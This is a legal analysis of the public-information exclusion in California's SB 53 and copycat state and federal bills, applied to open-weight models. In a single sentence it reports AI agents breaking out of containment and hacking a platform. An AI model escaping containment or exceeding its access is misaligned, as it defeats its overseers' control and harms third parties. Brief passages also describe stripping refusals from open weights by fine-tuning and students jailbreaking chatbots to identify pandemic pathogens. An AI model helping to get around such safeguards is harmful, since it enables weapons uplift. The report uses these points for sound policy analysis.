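# Do open-weight model outputs count as publicly accessible information in AI weapons law?

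## What California's law covers and what it leaves out

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is a 2025 state law about the risk that the most powerful AI models contribute to a catastrophe, including by helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The law excludes information that the public can already find elsewhere. This exclusion has become harder to interpret now that anyone can download capable AI models and run them in private, because a downloadable model's answer to a question about weapons may count as public information. If it does, a second company's model would create no legal risk by giving the same answer.

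Under California's law, the outputs of open-weight models do not count as publicly accessible information. The information must be accessible from a source other than a "foundation model", the statute's term for a general-purpose AI model, and the open-weight models at issue are foundation models. A company might still argue that its model contributed little to a weapon if the maker could have built it with an open-weight model. Companies also write the risk thresholds for their own models, and can choose in them what to compare a model with. Legislators may also decide to change the clause.

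Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026, apart from some provisions that start a year later. An overview in the National Law Review describes California as the first state to put broad safety and transparency duties on developers of advanced models. New York and Illinois have since followed with similar frameworks, as Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing the California law.

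### Open-weight and closed models

An AI model of this kind consists largely of its weights, the large set of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. How much control a developer keeps depends on what it does with the weights.

With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's servers, so every request and answer passes through machines the developer runs. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter both questions and answers, and flag the accounts of users who keep asking about nerve agents. If someone finds a way around these safeguards, the developer can quickly change them.

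The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights as a file. Anyone with suitable hardware, owned or rented, can copy the file and run the model without the developer learning who they are or what they ask. They can also remove the model's safeguards. Filters are separate programs that users can choose not to install. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but users can weaken or remove them by training the model further on examples of compliant answers. A license can forbid weapons work, but the developer cannot see breaches or recall copies that people already have.

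In its analysis of the bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that people who can easily access the code and parameters of an "open-source" tool, the older label for such models, can easily alter them. It also noted that independent experts cannot examine the inner workings of a closed tool. Developers do not always succeed in controlling their chatbots, either. The committee described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without specialized training got past the safeguards of various chatbots and, within an hour, identified four potential pandemic pathogens. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, a closed model's developer who learns of such a failure can fix it for every user at once.

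### Which models and developers the act covers

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a foundation model as one that a developer trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and made adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The definition sets no size threshold. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer.

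A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers.

Many models fall outside these limits, and some of them may be dangerous. While the bill was pending, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations argued in a letter, reprinted in the committee's analysis, that small firms can build models with similar capabilities, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof. The legislature partly conceded this in the act's findings, acknowledging that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary. A modest downloadable model may be exempt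 from all of the act's duties but still be a foundation model, and therefore not qualify as a public source.

The act has no separate rules for open-weight models. To "deploy" a frontier model means to make it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes publishing the weights. A covered developer that releases its weights therefore owes the same disclosures as one that keeps them private. The trade associations also wanted the bill to state explicitly that a developer's obligations end once unaffiliated parties have substantially modified its model, but the enacted text contains no such clause.

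### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Nearly every duty in the act refers to "catastrophic risk". This must be a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will "materially contribute" to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. All of the harm must come from a single incident. Deaths and serious injuries count together toward the 50, and a fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

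In that incident, the model must also have done one of a few listed things. The relevant one is giving "expert-level assistance" with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The act does not define the phrase. The committee explained that, before frontier models, such an act would have required expert-level knowledge, which suggests that legislators had in mind help that substitutes for an expert. The others are carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, and evading the control of the model's developer or user.

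The act then makes three exclusions from the risks it covers. The first is for lawful activity of the federal government. The second is for harm from a frontier model in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The third is the public-information exclusion.

### Duties to disclose, without a safety standard

A large frontier developer must write and publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds the company uses to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations it applies when a model reaches them, its use of outside assessors, and the security of weights it has not released. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a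 justification within 30 days.

Developers must issue a second document, the transparency report, whenever they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need only list a website, a contact mechanism, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize in the report their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of third-party involvement. Separately, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

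Frontier developers of either size have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, but the definition is narrow. Most of its categories require a death, an injury, or a catastrophic risk that has materialized. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, but the state judged that the episode did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

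None of this specifies how safe a model has to be. The committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. But a large developer must comply with its own framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about it. Only the Attorney General can sue, and may seek up to $1 million per violation. A company that published a lenient weapons threshold and honestly kept to it would be hard to fault under these provisions, although the act does not change its duties under other laws. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone much further by prohibiting the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk.

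Commentators disagree about whether disclosure is enough. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) dismisses the result as mere "disclosure of intentions". The advocacy group ARI, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. John Bailey defends the approach in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see the act as a way to generate evidence for later, better-informed rules. These views are closer than they look, since even the defenders treat transparency as a beginning. But the reliance on disclosure matters considerably for weapons risk,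 because the company makes the first judgment about what its model adds to the knowledge already in circulation and what to measure that addition against.

This may change soon. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. The recommendations, released on November 18, propose that the state, instead of the companies, set minimum standards for all AI developers, with independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). When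 Newsom signed the existing act, his office said the Department of Technology would recommend updates to the law every year (Governor of California, 2025), but the review the statute requires covers only the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, not the public-information exclusion.

### The public-information exclusion

Legislators added the exclusion in a late amendment. Under it, information that a frontier model outputs does not count as creating a catastrophic risk if it is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" and the public can get it "from a source other than a foundation model". The codified version in the legal database Counsel Stack has the same wording.

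Libraries hold a lot of the chemistry and microbiology that a weapons maker would need. Without an exclusion for publicly accessible information, a company might have to treat its model as contributing to mass murder when it repeats a textbook page. The exclusion lets developers and the state concentrate on help that people could not otherwise get.

The clause narrows the law's definition of catastrophic risk. If a model's answer falls within the exclusion, the risk from that information is no longer a catastrophic risk, so the developer doesn't have to assess it, describe mitigations for it or summarize the results. If downloadable models counted as public sources, every new release could reduce what other companies have to assess.

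### Baseline, marginal risk and uplift

The exclusion reflects an approach to risk that came to the legislature from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written by a group of experts whom Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. The committee's analysis quotes the experts as advising policymakers to "center their calculus around the marginal risk" and to ask whether foundation models create risks beyond those that society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines.

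Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to an existing situation, called the baseline. The committee used the search engine as its baseline. It reasoned that a search engine might lead someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, whereas a frontier model can pull that information together and guide the user through making one. Researchers call the resulting improvement in a person's ability to do a task "uplift". Marginal risk depends on uplift, how many people would try to do harm, and how much damage a successful attempt would cause.

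A model's measured uplift can depend heavily on the baseline. In a made-up example, 100 untrained people attempt a difficult laboratory procedure. Five succeed with a library and a search engine, and 15 succeed when they also have a new closed model. Compared with the library and search engine alone, the closed model's uplift is 10 successes in 100. But if an open-weight model that was already free to download would have raised the number to 14, the closed model's uplift over that baseline is only 1 in 100. The closed model's abilities are the same in both comparisons, and 15 people succeed with it either way.

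## The reading that the statute excludes every foundation model

Under California's exclusion, a developer assessing the information its closed model outputs may compare it with what a library or search engine provides, but not with a free open-weight model's answers. The developer therefore cannot leave an answer out of its risk assessment just because people could already get the same answer from a model they had downloaded.

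This reading depends on the exclusion's last phrase, but a developer also has to meet all the earlier conditions. Those conditions keep some kinds of help within the act's scope even when every fact involved is in a library.

### What the exclusion requires

The enacted text in AGORA excludes the risk from "information that a frontier model outputs". The weapons item in the main definition refers instead to "assistance", and the thresholds that a large developer must set concern "capabilities". Courts usually presume that a legislature that chose different words meant different things. A list of reagents is information. But if a model works out from a user's photograph why a cell culture failed and suggests what to change, "assistance" is the better description, because this is closer to what a laboratory supervisor does than to what a book offers.

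A developer could answer that each suggestion is still text, and text conveys information. The act defines neither word, so a court might agree. The developer would then have to show that a public source contains similar advice, and such a source will rarely exist for advice tailored to one person's failed experiment.

The exclusion applies to particular information, not to a model as a whole. If a model can both recite a textbook and troubleshoot an experiment, the developer can set the recitation aside but must still assess the troubleshooting.

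The public must also have access to the information. The act does not define "publicly accessible". A library book or an open website clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a journal article behind an expensive subscription qualifies, or a stolen document that circulates on an obscure forum. Because of the word "otherwise", this access must exist apart from the frontier model's own output, so a developer cannot make information publicly accessible merely by letting everyone get it from its chatbot.

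The public version must be "in a substantially similar form", which matters most when the facts are public but scattered. For example, forty papers might each describe part of a procedure, with some in Russian and several contradicting one another. A model that reconciles them into one set of instructions for a beginner has produced something that none of the papers contains. Because this condition is about presentation, a developer could not meet it by arguing that the facts are the same and only the presentation has changed. The Assembly committee's contrast between search engines and frontier models would have little point if scattered papers and compiled instructions counted as similar.

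The last condition is that the information be available "from a source other than a foundation model". The definition of a foundation model depends only on broad training data, generality and adaptability, so it doesn't matter what a model's size, price, license or country of origin is, or whether its weights are published. Neither a downloadable model nor a free closed chatbot therefore counts as a public source.

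The phrase does not exclude all AI, however. A model trained only on protein sequences, and built only to propose new ones, is arguably not designed for generality of output. If so, it is not a foundation model, and a downloadable copy might meet the last condition. This argument does not apply to general-purpose language models.

### Frontier models and foundation models in one sentence

The exclusion uses both of the act's terms for powerful AI models in one sentence. The information has to come from a frontier model, and the public source must not be a foundation model. If legislators had wanted to rule out only the large models the act regulates, they could have written "frontier model" both times.

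Other provisions suggest that the legislature knew the difference between foundation models and frontier models. The act encourages developers to report safety incidents involving "foundation models that are not frontier models", a category that would be empty if the two terms meant the same thing. The legislature's finding about future risks from foundation models "behind the frontier" likewise implies that a smaller model can be a foundation model.

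A developer might still argue that the source is the website hosting the weights, which is not a foundation model. But the weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can read a laboratory procedure in them, so the information in the file is not in a form similar to the model's answer. To get the answer, a person has to run the model, and the source is then a foundation model.

"A foundation model" could also mean only the model under assessment, in which case the phrase would merely stop a developer from citing its own product. But the word "otherwise" already prevents that, and legislators who meant one particular model would more naturally have written "the frontier model", which they had just mentioned.

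The remaining argument is that the result is absurd, because a company would have to assess the risk of giving answers that anyone can already get for free. Courts sometimes depart from literal wording to avoid an absurd result, but this result is at most inconvenient. The act requires the company to assess the risk, explain how it manages it and publish a summary, but doesn't forbid the company to release its model. A state could reasonably want to know about the risk from foundation models as a class, even when no single model adds much to it. The search-engine comparison in the experts' report also fits a baseline that contains no foundation models. The exclusion doesn't settle whether a model "materially contributes" to a harm that another model could also have enabled, because that is a separate requirement.

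### What SB 1047 would have counted

The vetoed SB 1047 had a similar exclusion with a different last phrase. The bill covered "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a weapon whose creation or use a model had caused or materially enabled. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) excluded harm from information if an "ordinary person" could reasonably access it in public sources that were neither a covered model nor a "covered model derivative".

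Until 2027, a covered model was one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model at great expense also counted. Derivatives included exact copies of covered models, modified copies, and copies combined with other software. The bill therefore disqualified only covered models and their derivatives as sources, so a smaller general-purpose model could be a public source, just as a book could.

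Commenters in an online forum noticed this during the 2024 debate over the bill. One argued that models the bill did not cover already made nearly all published knowledge available to ordinary people, so a covered model's developer would have had to worry only when its model contributed something close to original intellectual work. Another objected that an output is not "accessible" merely because a model could produce it, since a fake image of a particular person does not exist until somebody makes it. This objection works well for fake images but is weaker for a known chemical procedure, which already exists and which a model can restate on request.

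SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's phrase "ordinary person", which left room to dispute whether a paper was accessible to ordinary people who could download it but not understand it. Under SB 53, the dispute is about whether a model's output is similar in form to the paper. A plain-language explanation is not obviously similar in form to a paper that only a virologist can follow, so the newer wording may keep such explanations within the act.

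Changes to the computing threshold would also affect the two exclusions differently. From 2027, a California agency could have changed SB 1047's threshold, and each change could have added or removed models that counted as public sources. Under SB 53, if the state changes the threshold for a frontier model, the definition of a foundation model stays the same, and so does the set of sources that a developer may cite.

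### Beam under the two wordings

The recent release of Beam illustrates the difference. Marshall (2026) reported in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that Reflection AI released the weights of Beam, its first open model, on October 16, 2026. Beam has 501 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, so only some of them are active when it processes each token (a word or a piece of one). A Korean summary of Reflection's announcement, *Reflection AI, 활성 23B로 추론 연산을 줄인 501B 오픈 웨이트 모델 Beam* (2026), puts the number of active parameters at 23 billion.

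Reflection trained Beam in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. This takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. Assuming 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens, the total is:

6 × (23.4 × 10^9) × (23.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

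That is about a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold. The token count is the least certain number here, but Reflection would have needed more than 700 trillion tokens to reach the threshold in pretraining alone.

The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. SB 53 explicitly includes this stage in the count. According to the Korean summary, Reflection used 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks and generated more than 100 million attempts. That is about 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds. If each chip averaged 10^15 useful operations per second, around a fifth of its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the stage took about 2.5 × 10^25 operations. The total for both stages would be 2.9 × 10^25, less than a third of the threshold. To reach 10^26, the chips would have had to average nearly four times the assumed rate, which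 is unlikely because generating text one token at a time leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

The number of attempts provides a check. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes about six more. If 100 million attempts averaged 100,000 tokens each, the stage took about 1.9 × 10^24 operations. The total would reach the threshold only if attempts averaged more than five million tokens. The two estimates are rough, since they differ by a factor of 13, but both put Beam well below 10^26.

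Beam is therefore very probably not a frontier model under SB 53, and it would not have been a covered model under SB 1047. It is still a foundation model, because it is a large language model that people can adapt to many tasks beyond the coding, reasoning and agent work Reflection designed it for.

When Reflection announced Beam on October 5, only people it admitted from a waiting list could use the model. Eleven days later, anyone could download it. Under SB 1047's wording, the release could have made any weapons-relevant information Beam outputs count as publicly accessible, and every developer of a covered model could then have relied on the exclusion for the same information. Under SB 53, the release did not change what other developers may exclude.

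### How the exclusion entered SB 53

In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed a version of SB 53 whose definition of catastrophic risk did not yet have an exception for public information. That version set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people and defined "dangerous capability" separately. It did not use the term "frontier model". Its duties concerned foundation models, and the computing threshold was part of the definition of a large developer.

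The September 5 version was much narrower. In its September analysis, the committee listed the new exclusion for public information among the changes that legislators had made "to address opposition concerns". In other concessions, they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. In that list, the committee gave no separate reason for the exclusion's last phrase.

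A developer could argue from this history that legislators added the exclusion to relieve companies like itself, so courts should read it generously. But the history also supports a narrower reading, because a compromise extends only as far as its agreed wording. A year earlier, SB 1047, by the same author, had contained a phrase more favorable to developers, which SB 53 did not reuse.

A drafting slip could explain why the exclusion says "foundation model", but it is not a natural explanation, because the same sentence uses "frontier model" a few words earlier. The September amendments had introduced "frontier model" for large models. "Foundation model" was the July bill's term for the models it regulated, so the drafters may have kept using it out of habit, but even in July its definition had no size threshold and so covered small models.

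### The same wording in New York, Illinois and Congress

New York has copied California's exclusion. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and a bill amending it on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original article with one much closer to California's law. It contains the exclusion word for word and the same three-part definition of a foundation model. The companion bill in the New York State Legislature, A9449, words the exclusion identically.

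New York's legislative findings have no counterpart to California's finding about models behind the frontier, so that supporting evidence is missing there. The operative text still defines the two kinds of model separately, and the argument from the exclusion's wording is just as strong. Enforcement against developers begins in January 2027, as Morrison Foerster explain in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

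Illinois's SB 315 uses the same words. Its engrossed text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also encourages reports of incidents involving foundation models that are not frontier models, as California's law does. Unlike California's law, the bill requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. An auditor may therefore have to judge whether a company complied when it left a risk out of its assessment because a downloadable model posed the same risk.

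Proposals in Congress are less consistent. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated June 2, 2026, addresses public information in its main definition rather than in a separate exclusion. Under that definition, a model creates a catastrophic risk if it provides "assistance that is not publicly available" in developing or releasing a weapon. The phrase does not disqualify foundation models as sources. If anyone can download Beam and get the same help from it, a developer has a good argument that the help is publicly available. Of all these texts, the draft gives the most support to treating open-weight model outputs as publicly available.

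The draft matters for California because it has a section on the "federalization" of state laws that regulate the development of AI models. If Congress passed such a law, its wording could replace the states'.

Seven weeks later, a second federal text, the U.S. House of Representatives bill *FRONTIER Act* (2026), combined the two approaches. It includes California's exclusion with the foundation-model phrase intact, but it also keeps the June draft's condition that the assistance not be publicly available, and extends that condition to cyber weapons. A developer could argue that help from a downloadable model is publicly available, that the main definition is therefore not met, and that the exclusion never applies.

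The best reply is that the developer's reading would give the exclusion's last phrase almost no effect in weapons cases. Congress would have disqualified foundation models as sources in one paragraph after allowing them in the previous one, and courts try to avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless. The developer could respond that "assistance" differs from "information" and that Congress may have chosen a different test for each. Both arguments are reasonable. If the bill advances, its sponsors could remove the problem by adding the foundation-model phrase to the main definition.

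The federal drafters were thinking about open weights, since both texts give the release of a model's weights as an example of a change that may call for a new risk assessment. But neither text mentions open-weight models where it deals with public availability.

| Text | Weapons provision | Sources of public information | Could Beam be a public source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Mass-casualty harm that a covered model caused or materially enabled | Any source except a covered model or its derivative | Probably |
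| SB 53, New York's S8828 and Illinois's SB 315 | "Expert-level assistance" | Any source except a foundation model | No |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | "Assistance that is not publicly available" | No separate exclusion | Arguably yes |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | "Assistance that is not publicly available" | Any source except a foundation model | Not under the exclusion, but arguably under the main definition |

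### Summaries that leave out the last phrase

Many people will know the exclusion only from a summary, and some summaries omit the words that decide this issue. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the definition as excluding "risks from publicly accessible information". A reader who knows that anyone can download a capable model could easily conclude that the law ignores its answers because they are publicly accessible. That conclusion does not follow once the exclusion's last phrase is restored. DLA Piper (2025) quoted the phrase in its summary, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the New York version in full.

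The legislature's staff shortened the exclusion in the same way. The synopsis of the committee's September analysis describes an exemption for information "in substantially the same form as a publicly available source", without mentioning foundation models. Another analysis from the California Legislature repeats this description. California courts consult committee analyses when a statute is ambiguous, so a developer could cite these documents as evidence of what legislators believed they were voting for. But the committee set out the complete exclusion a page after its synopsis. The shorter version looks like an ordinary abbreviation, and a court would have little reason to prefer it to the enacted text.

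Relying on a shortened version of the exclusion could cause a company legal trouble. Suppose a large developer finds its model gives serious help with a pathogen, decides that an open-weight model gives the same help, and publishes a statement that its own model poses no catastrophic risk. If the exclusion does not apply and the risk is otherwise within the definition, the statement may be materially false. The act protects a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable under the circumstances. The company might well have acted in good faith, but it would struggle to show that it was reasonable to overlook an express phrase in the statute.

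The mistake could also affect employees. One ground for whistleblower protection under the act is a reasonable belief that the employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk". If the outputs of downloadable models counted as public information, a safety researcher who reported that a closed model gave similar help could find it harder to rely on this ground.

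### Who could interpret the exclusion

No known court decision, regulation or official guidance interprets the exclusion, in California or in the states that copied it. The case for the strict reading therefore rests on the text and its history.

An early ruling on the exclusion is unlikely in California. Only the Attorney General can seek the act's penalties for breaches of a developer's duties, so a competitor or resident cannot bring a test case. Employees can sue under the act's whistleblower provisions, but a court would have to interpret the exclusion only if the employee's claim depended on it. The July version of the bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power. The act lets the Office of Emergency Services adopt regulations that recognize equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, but those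 regulations would not address public information. The Department of Technology's yearly review does not have to cover the exclusion either.

A New York regulator may be the first to interpret the exclusion. The RAISE Act gives state regulators direct authority to make rules, whereas SB 53 relies on recommendations to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The RAISE Act assigns rulemaking to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. From 2028, that office must also publish an annual report and can use it to recommend changes to any part of the article, including the exclusion. New York's interpretation would not bind California's courts or its Attorney General, but they would find it hard to ignore because the wording is identical.

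## How released models could still affect a legal risk assessment

A downloadable model is not a public source under the exclusion, but a developer could still try to use one in its risk assessment. It might point to web pages that contain the model's answers, or argue that an attacker with a free alternative did not need the developer's model. It might also rely on a separate exclusion for harm that a model causes together with other software. Its most practical option is to include a comparison with released models in its risk thresholds.

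No known court decision applies these arguments to SB 53. The legal rules below come from the act, California's standard jury instructions, and court decisions about faucets, car crashes, tobacco and asbestos. Applying them to AI models is this report's own interpretation, and a judge might apply them differently.

Suppose the closed model in the earlier made-up trial belongs to Arden, a large frontier developer that ran the trial before releasing the model. The open-weight model is called Delta. The beginners in the trial attempted a harmless procedure that takes the same skills as making a dangerous virus. Five of 100 succeeded with a library and a search engine, 15 with Arden's model and 14 with Delta. Arden would like to conclude that its model adds almost nothing.

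### Open-weight answers copied onto a website

Someone asks Delta how to fix a common fault in the procedure and posts the answer on an open website. Arden's model gives nearly the same answer. The public can now read Delta's answer without running any model. Whether the exclusion applies depends on whether the "source" is the page or Delta.

The wording supports treating the page as the source, because the exclusion depends on where the public can get the information, and a reader gets it from the page. The exclusion also requires only "a source" that is not a foundation model, so the page would be enough even if Delta is also a source.

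But "source" can also mean origin, and the origin of the text is Delta. The California Supreme Court chose between similar meanings in *People ex rel. Lungren v. Superior Court (American Standard, Inc.)* (1996). Proposition 65, which California voters adopted in 1986, forbids businesses to release certain toxic chemicals into a "source of drinking water". The Attorney General sued 16 faucet manufacturers and distributors, alleging that their faucets leached lead into the water. The companies replied that a source was where the water originates, such as a lake or a river. The court found in the dictionary that a source could also be a point of "procurement", which would include a faucet. It held, by five votes to two, that the law covered water in a faucet, largely because the voters had wanted to protect the water that people drink.

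The faucet decision gives Arden a usable definition of "source", since a web page is a point of procurement. The court's reasoning helps Arden less. A broad meaning of "source" protected more people under Proposition 65, but SB 53 uses the word in an exclusion, so a broad meaning there leaves out more risks. A court that put the protective purpose first could therefore choose the narrower meaning and trace the text back to Delta. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes.

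Arden might invoke the rule that courts read penal laws in the defendant's favor. The faucet companies also invoked it, because Proposition 65 carries civil penalties. The California Supreme Court answered that the rule generally applies to criminal statutes, and that courts generally interpret broadly the civil laws that protect the public.

Still, Arden has a good reply based on the exclusion's purpose, which is to spare developers from treating as a new danger what people can already read elsewhere. Anyone with a browser can read the posted answer as easily as a textbook page, and it is equally useful whoever wrote it. A test based on authorship would also be hard to apply. Many pages have no label showing whether a model wrote them, people edit what models write, and a developer would have to investigate the history of every page it wanted to cite.

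Somebody could easily put 100,000 laboratory questions to Delta and publish all the answers. If all those pages counted, the information Delta can provide would become public after all, and the legislature's decision to disqualify foundation models would achieve very little. The word "otherwise" prevents Arden from posting its own model's answers and citing them, but it does not clearly prevent Arden from doing the same with Delta's.

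A court would probably apply the exclusion to an ordinary page that people find and read, but resist applying it to a collection that someone generated to get around the act. The exclusion's text does not make this distinction, so the court would have to base it on the act's purpose.

Even winning this point completely would not help Arden much, because a static page cannot respond to a user who reports that the first fix failed. A website that runs Delta to write a new answer for each visitor can respond, but its visitors are then using a foundation model through a browser.

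### But-for and substantial-factor causation

Arden could argue instead that its model would not "materially contribute" to an attack that the attacker could have carried out with Delta. The act requires a material contribution but does not define one. Lawyers would probably look to tort law, which decides when one person must compensate another for an injury, because California courts have often applied it to harms with several causes.

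The usual starting point is the "but-for" test, under which a person's conduct caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. California includes this test in a broader one, which asks whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), an instruction that judges read to juries, conduct is a substantial factor if a reasonable person would think it helped to cause the harm. A remote or trivial connection is not enough, but the conduct need not be the only cause. An optional last sentence adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if "the same harm would have occurred without that conduct."

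Arden's argument depends on that sentence. Of the cases in the instruction's notes, *Soule v. General Motors* is the best precedent for it. A motorist blamed a car defect for two broken ankles, and General Motors presented evidence that the force of the crash would have broken them anyway. The California Supreme Court held that the company was entitled to have the jury told that the defect was not a substantial factor if the ankles would have broken without it. Arden would say that Delta is like the force of the crash, since the attack would have happened with or without Arden's model.

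The crash, however, really happened, whereas an attacker who used only Arden's model never used Delta. Arden would have to show that this attacker would have switched to Delta and caused the same harm with it. Its own trial offers some support, because 14 beginners succeeded with Delta and 15 with Arden's model. But even if Arden's group would have done as well with Delta as the Delta group did, at least one of its 15 successes depended on Arden's model.

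In a lawsuit for damages, those numbers might be enough for Arden's defense. The injured person generally has to prove that causation is more likely than not, and one in 15 is far below half. The person could reply that real attackers are not trial participants, and that this attacker might not have known about Delta or been able to run it. An attack with Delta might also have come months later and hurt different people, in which case it would not have been "the same harm".

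### Harm with more than one sufficient cause

The analysis changes if the attacker uses both models. Suppose the attacker prepares one batch of virus with Arden's help and another with Delta's, then releases both at once, and either batch alone would have killed everyone who died. Under the but-for test, neither developer caused the deaths, because the other's batch would have killed the same people. California law avoids this result. The Judicial Council of California tells judges to leave the but-for sentence out of the jury instruction when there are "concurrent independent causes", meaning forces that operate independently at the same time, each sufficient to cause the harm. The jury then decides only whether each was a substantial factor.

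Alternatively, the attacker may have needed both models for a single batch, using Delta to plan the work and Arden's model to diagnose repeated failures. Each model is then a but-for cause. Under instruction 431 in the Judicial Council of California's *Civil Jury Instructions* (2026), a negligent defendant cannot avoid responsibility just because another person, condition or event was also a substantial factor. Delta therefore helps Arden's defense most if the attacker never used it.

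Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider a harder case in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization in London. They imagine a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mining company could argue that its failure to protect the worker made no difference, because the other four would have caused the disease anyway. If courts accepted this argument from all five, no company would be liable for a death they caused together. The researchers note that courts in some jurisdictions would hold each company liable, and suggest that AI companies could be treated the same way when several models contribute to one person's injury. They leave a full legal analysis to others.

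California has a precedent that closely fits the five mines. In *Major v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco*, which the notes to instruction 430 quote, a state appeal court approved a trial judge's refusal to give a but-for instruction. The court reasoned that several causes can be multiple sufficient causes even when none is enough alone, as long as some combinations of them are. Selling something harmful does not automatically rule out the but-for test, however. In another tobacco case, the Ninth Circuit (2020), a federal appeals court, approved a but-for instruction because the claim did not involve concurrent independent causes.

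The main California authority on asbestos, the California Supreme Court's *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois, Inc.* (1997), goes further by accepting proof that a product contributed to the risk of disease. A sheet metal worker had died of lung cancer after 40 years at a naval shipyard, where he breathed dust from many companies' products. Medical science could not show which fibers had started the tumor. His family had used a local rule that required Owens-Illinois to prove its insulation was not a cause. The court rejected that rule and kept the burden on the family, but reduced what they had to prove. They had to show only that exposure to the company's product was, in reasonable medical probability, a substantial factor contributing to the worker's *risk* of cancer. The contribution only had to be more than "negligible or theoretical". The jury had put the company's share of the fault at 1.2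 percent, and the court found that the mistaken rule had done no harm.

A test based on contribution to risk resembles SB 53's definition more than the but-for test does, because the act also concerns risk. But the court designed that test for asbestos cancers, where nobody can tell which fiber caused the disease. An AI company's logs may contain the exact answers its model gave an attacker, so a court would have less reason to relax the ordinary rules. The shipyard worker had also breathed in the fibers, whereas a model the attacker never opened is more like a sixth mine where the miner never worked. So neither the asbestos cases nor GovAI's analogy answers Arden's best argument, which is about an alternative that nobody used.

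### What "materially contribute" means before any harm occurs

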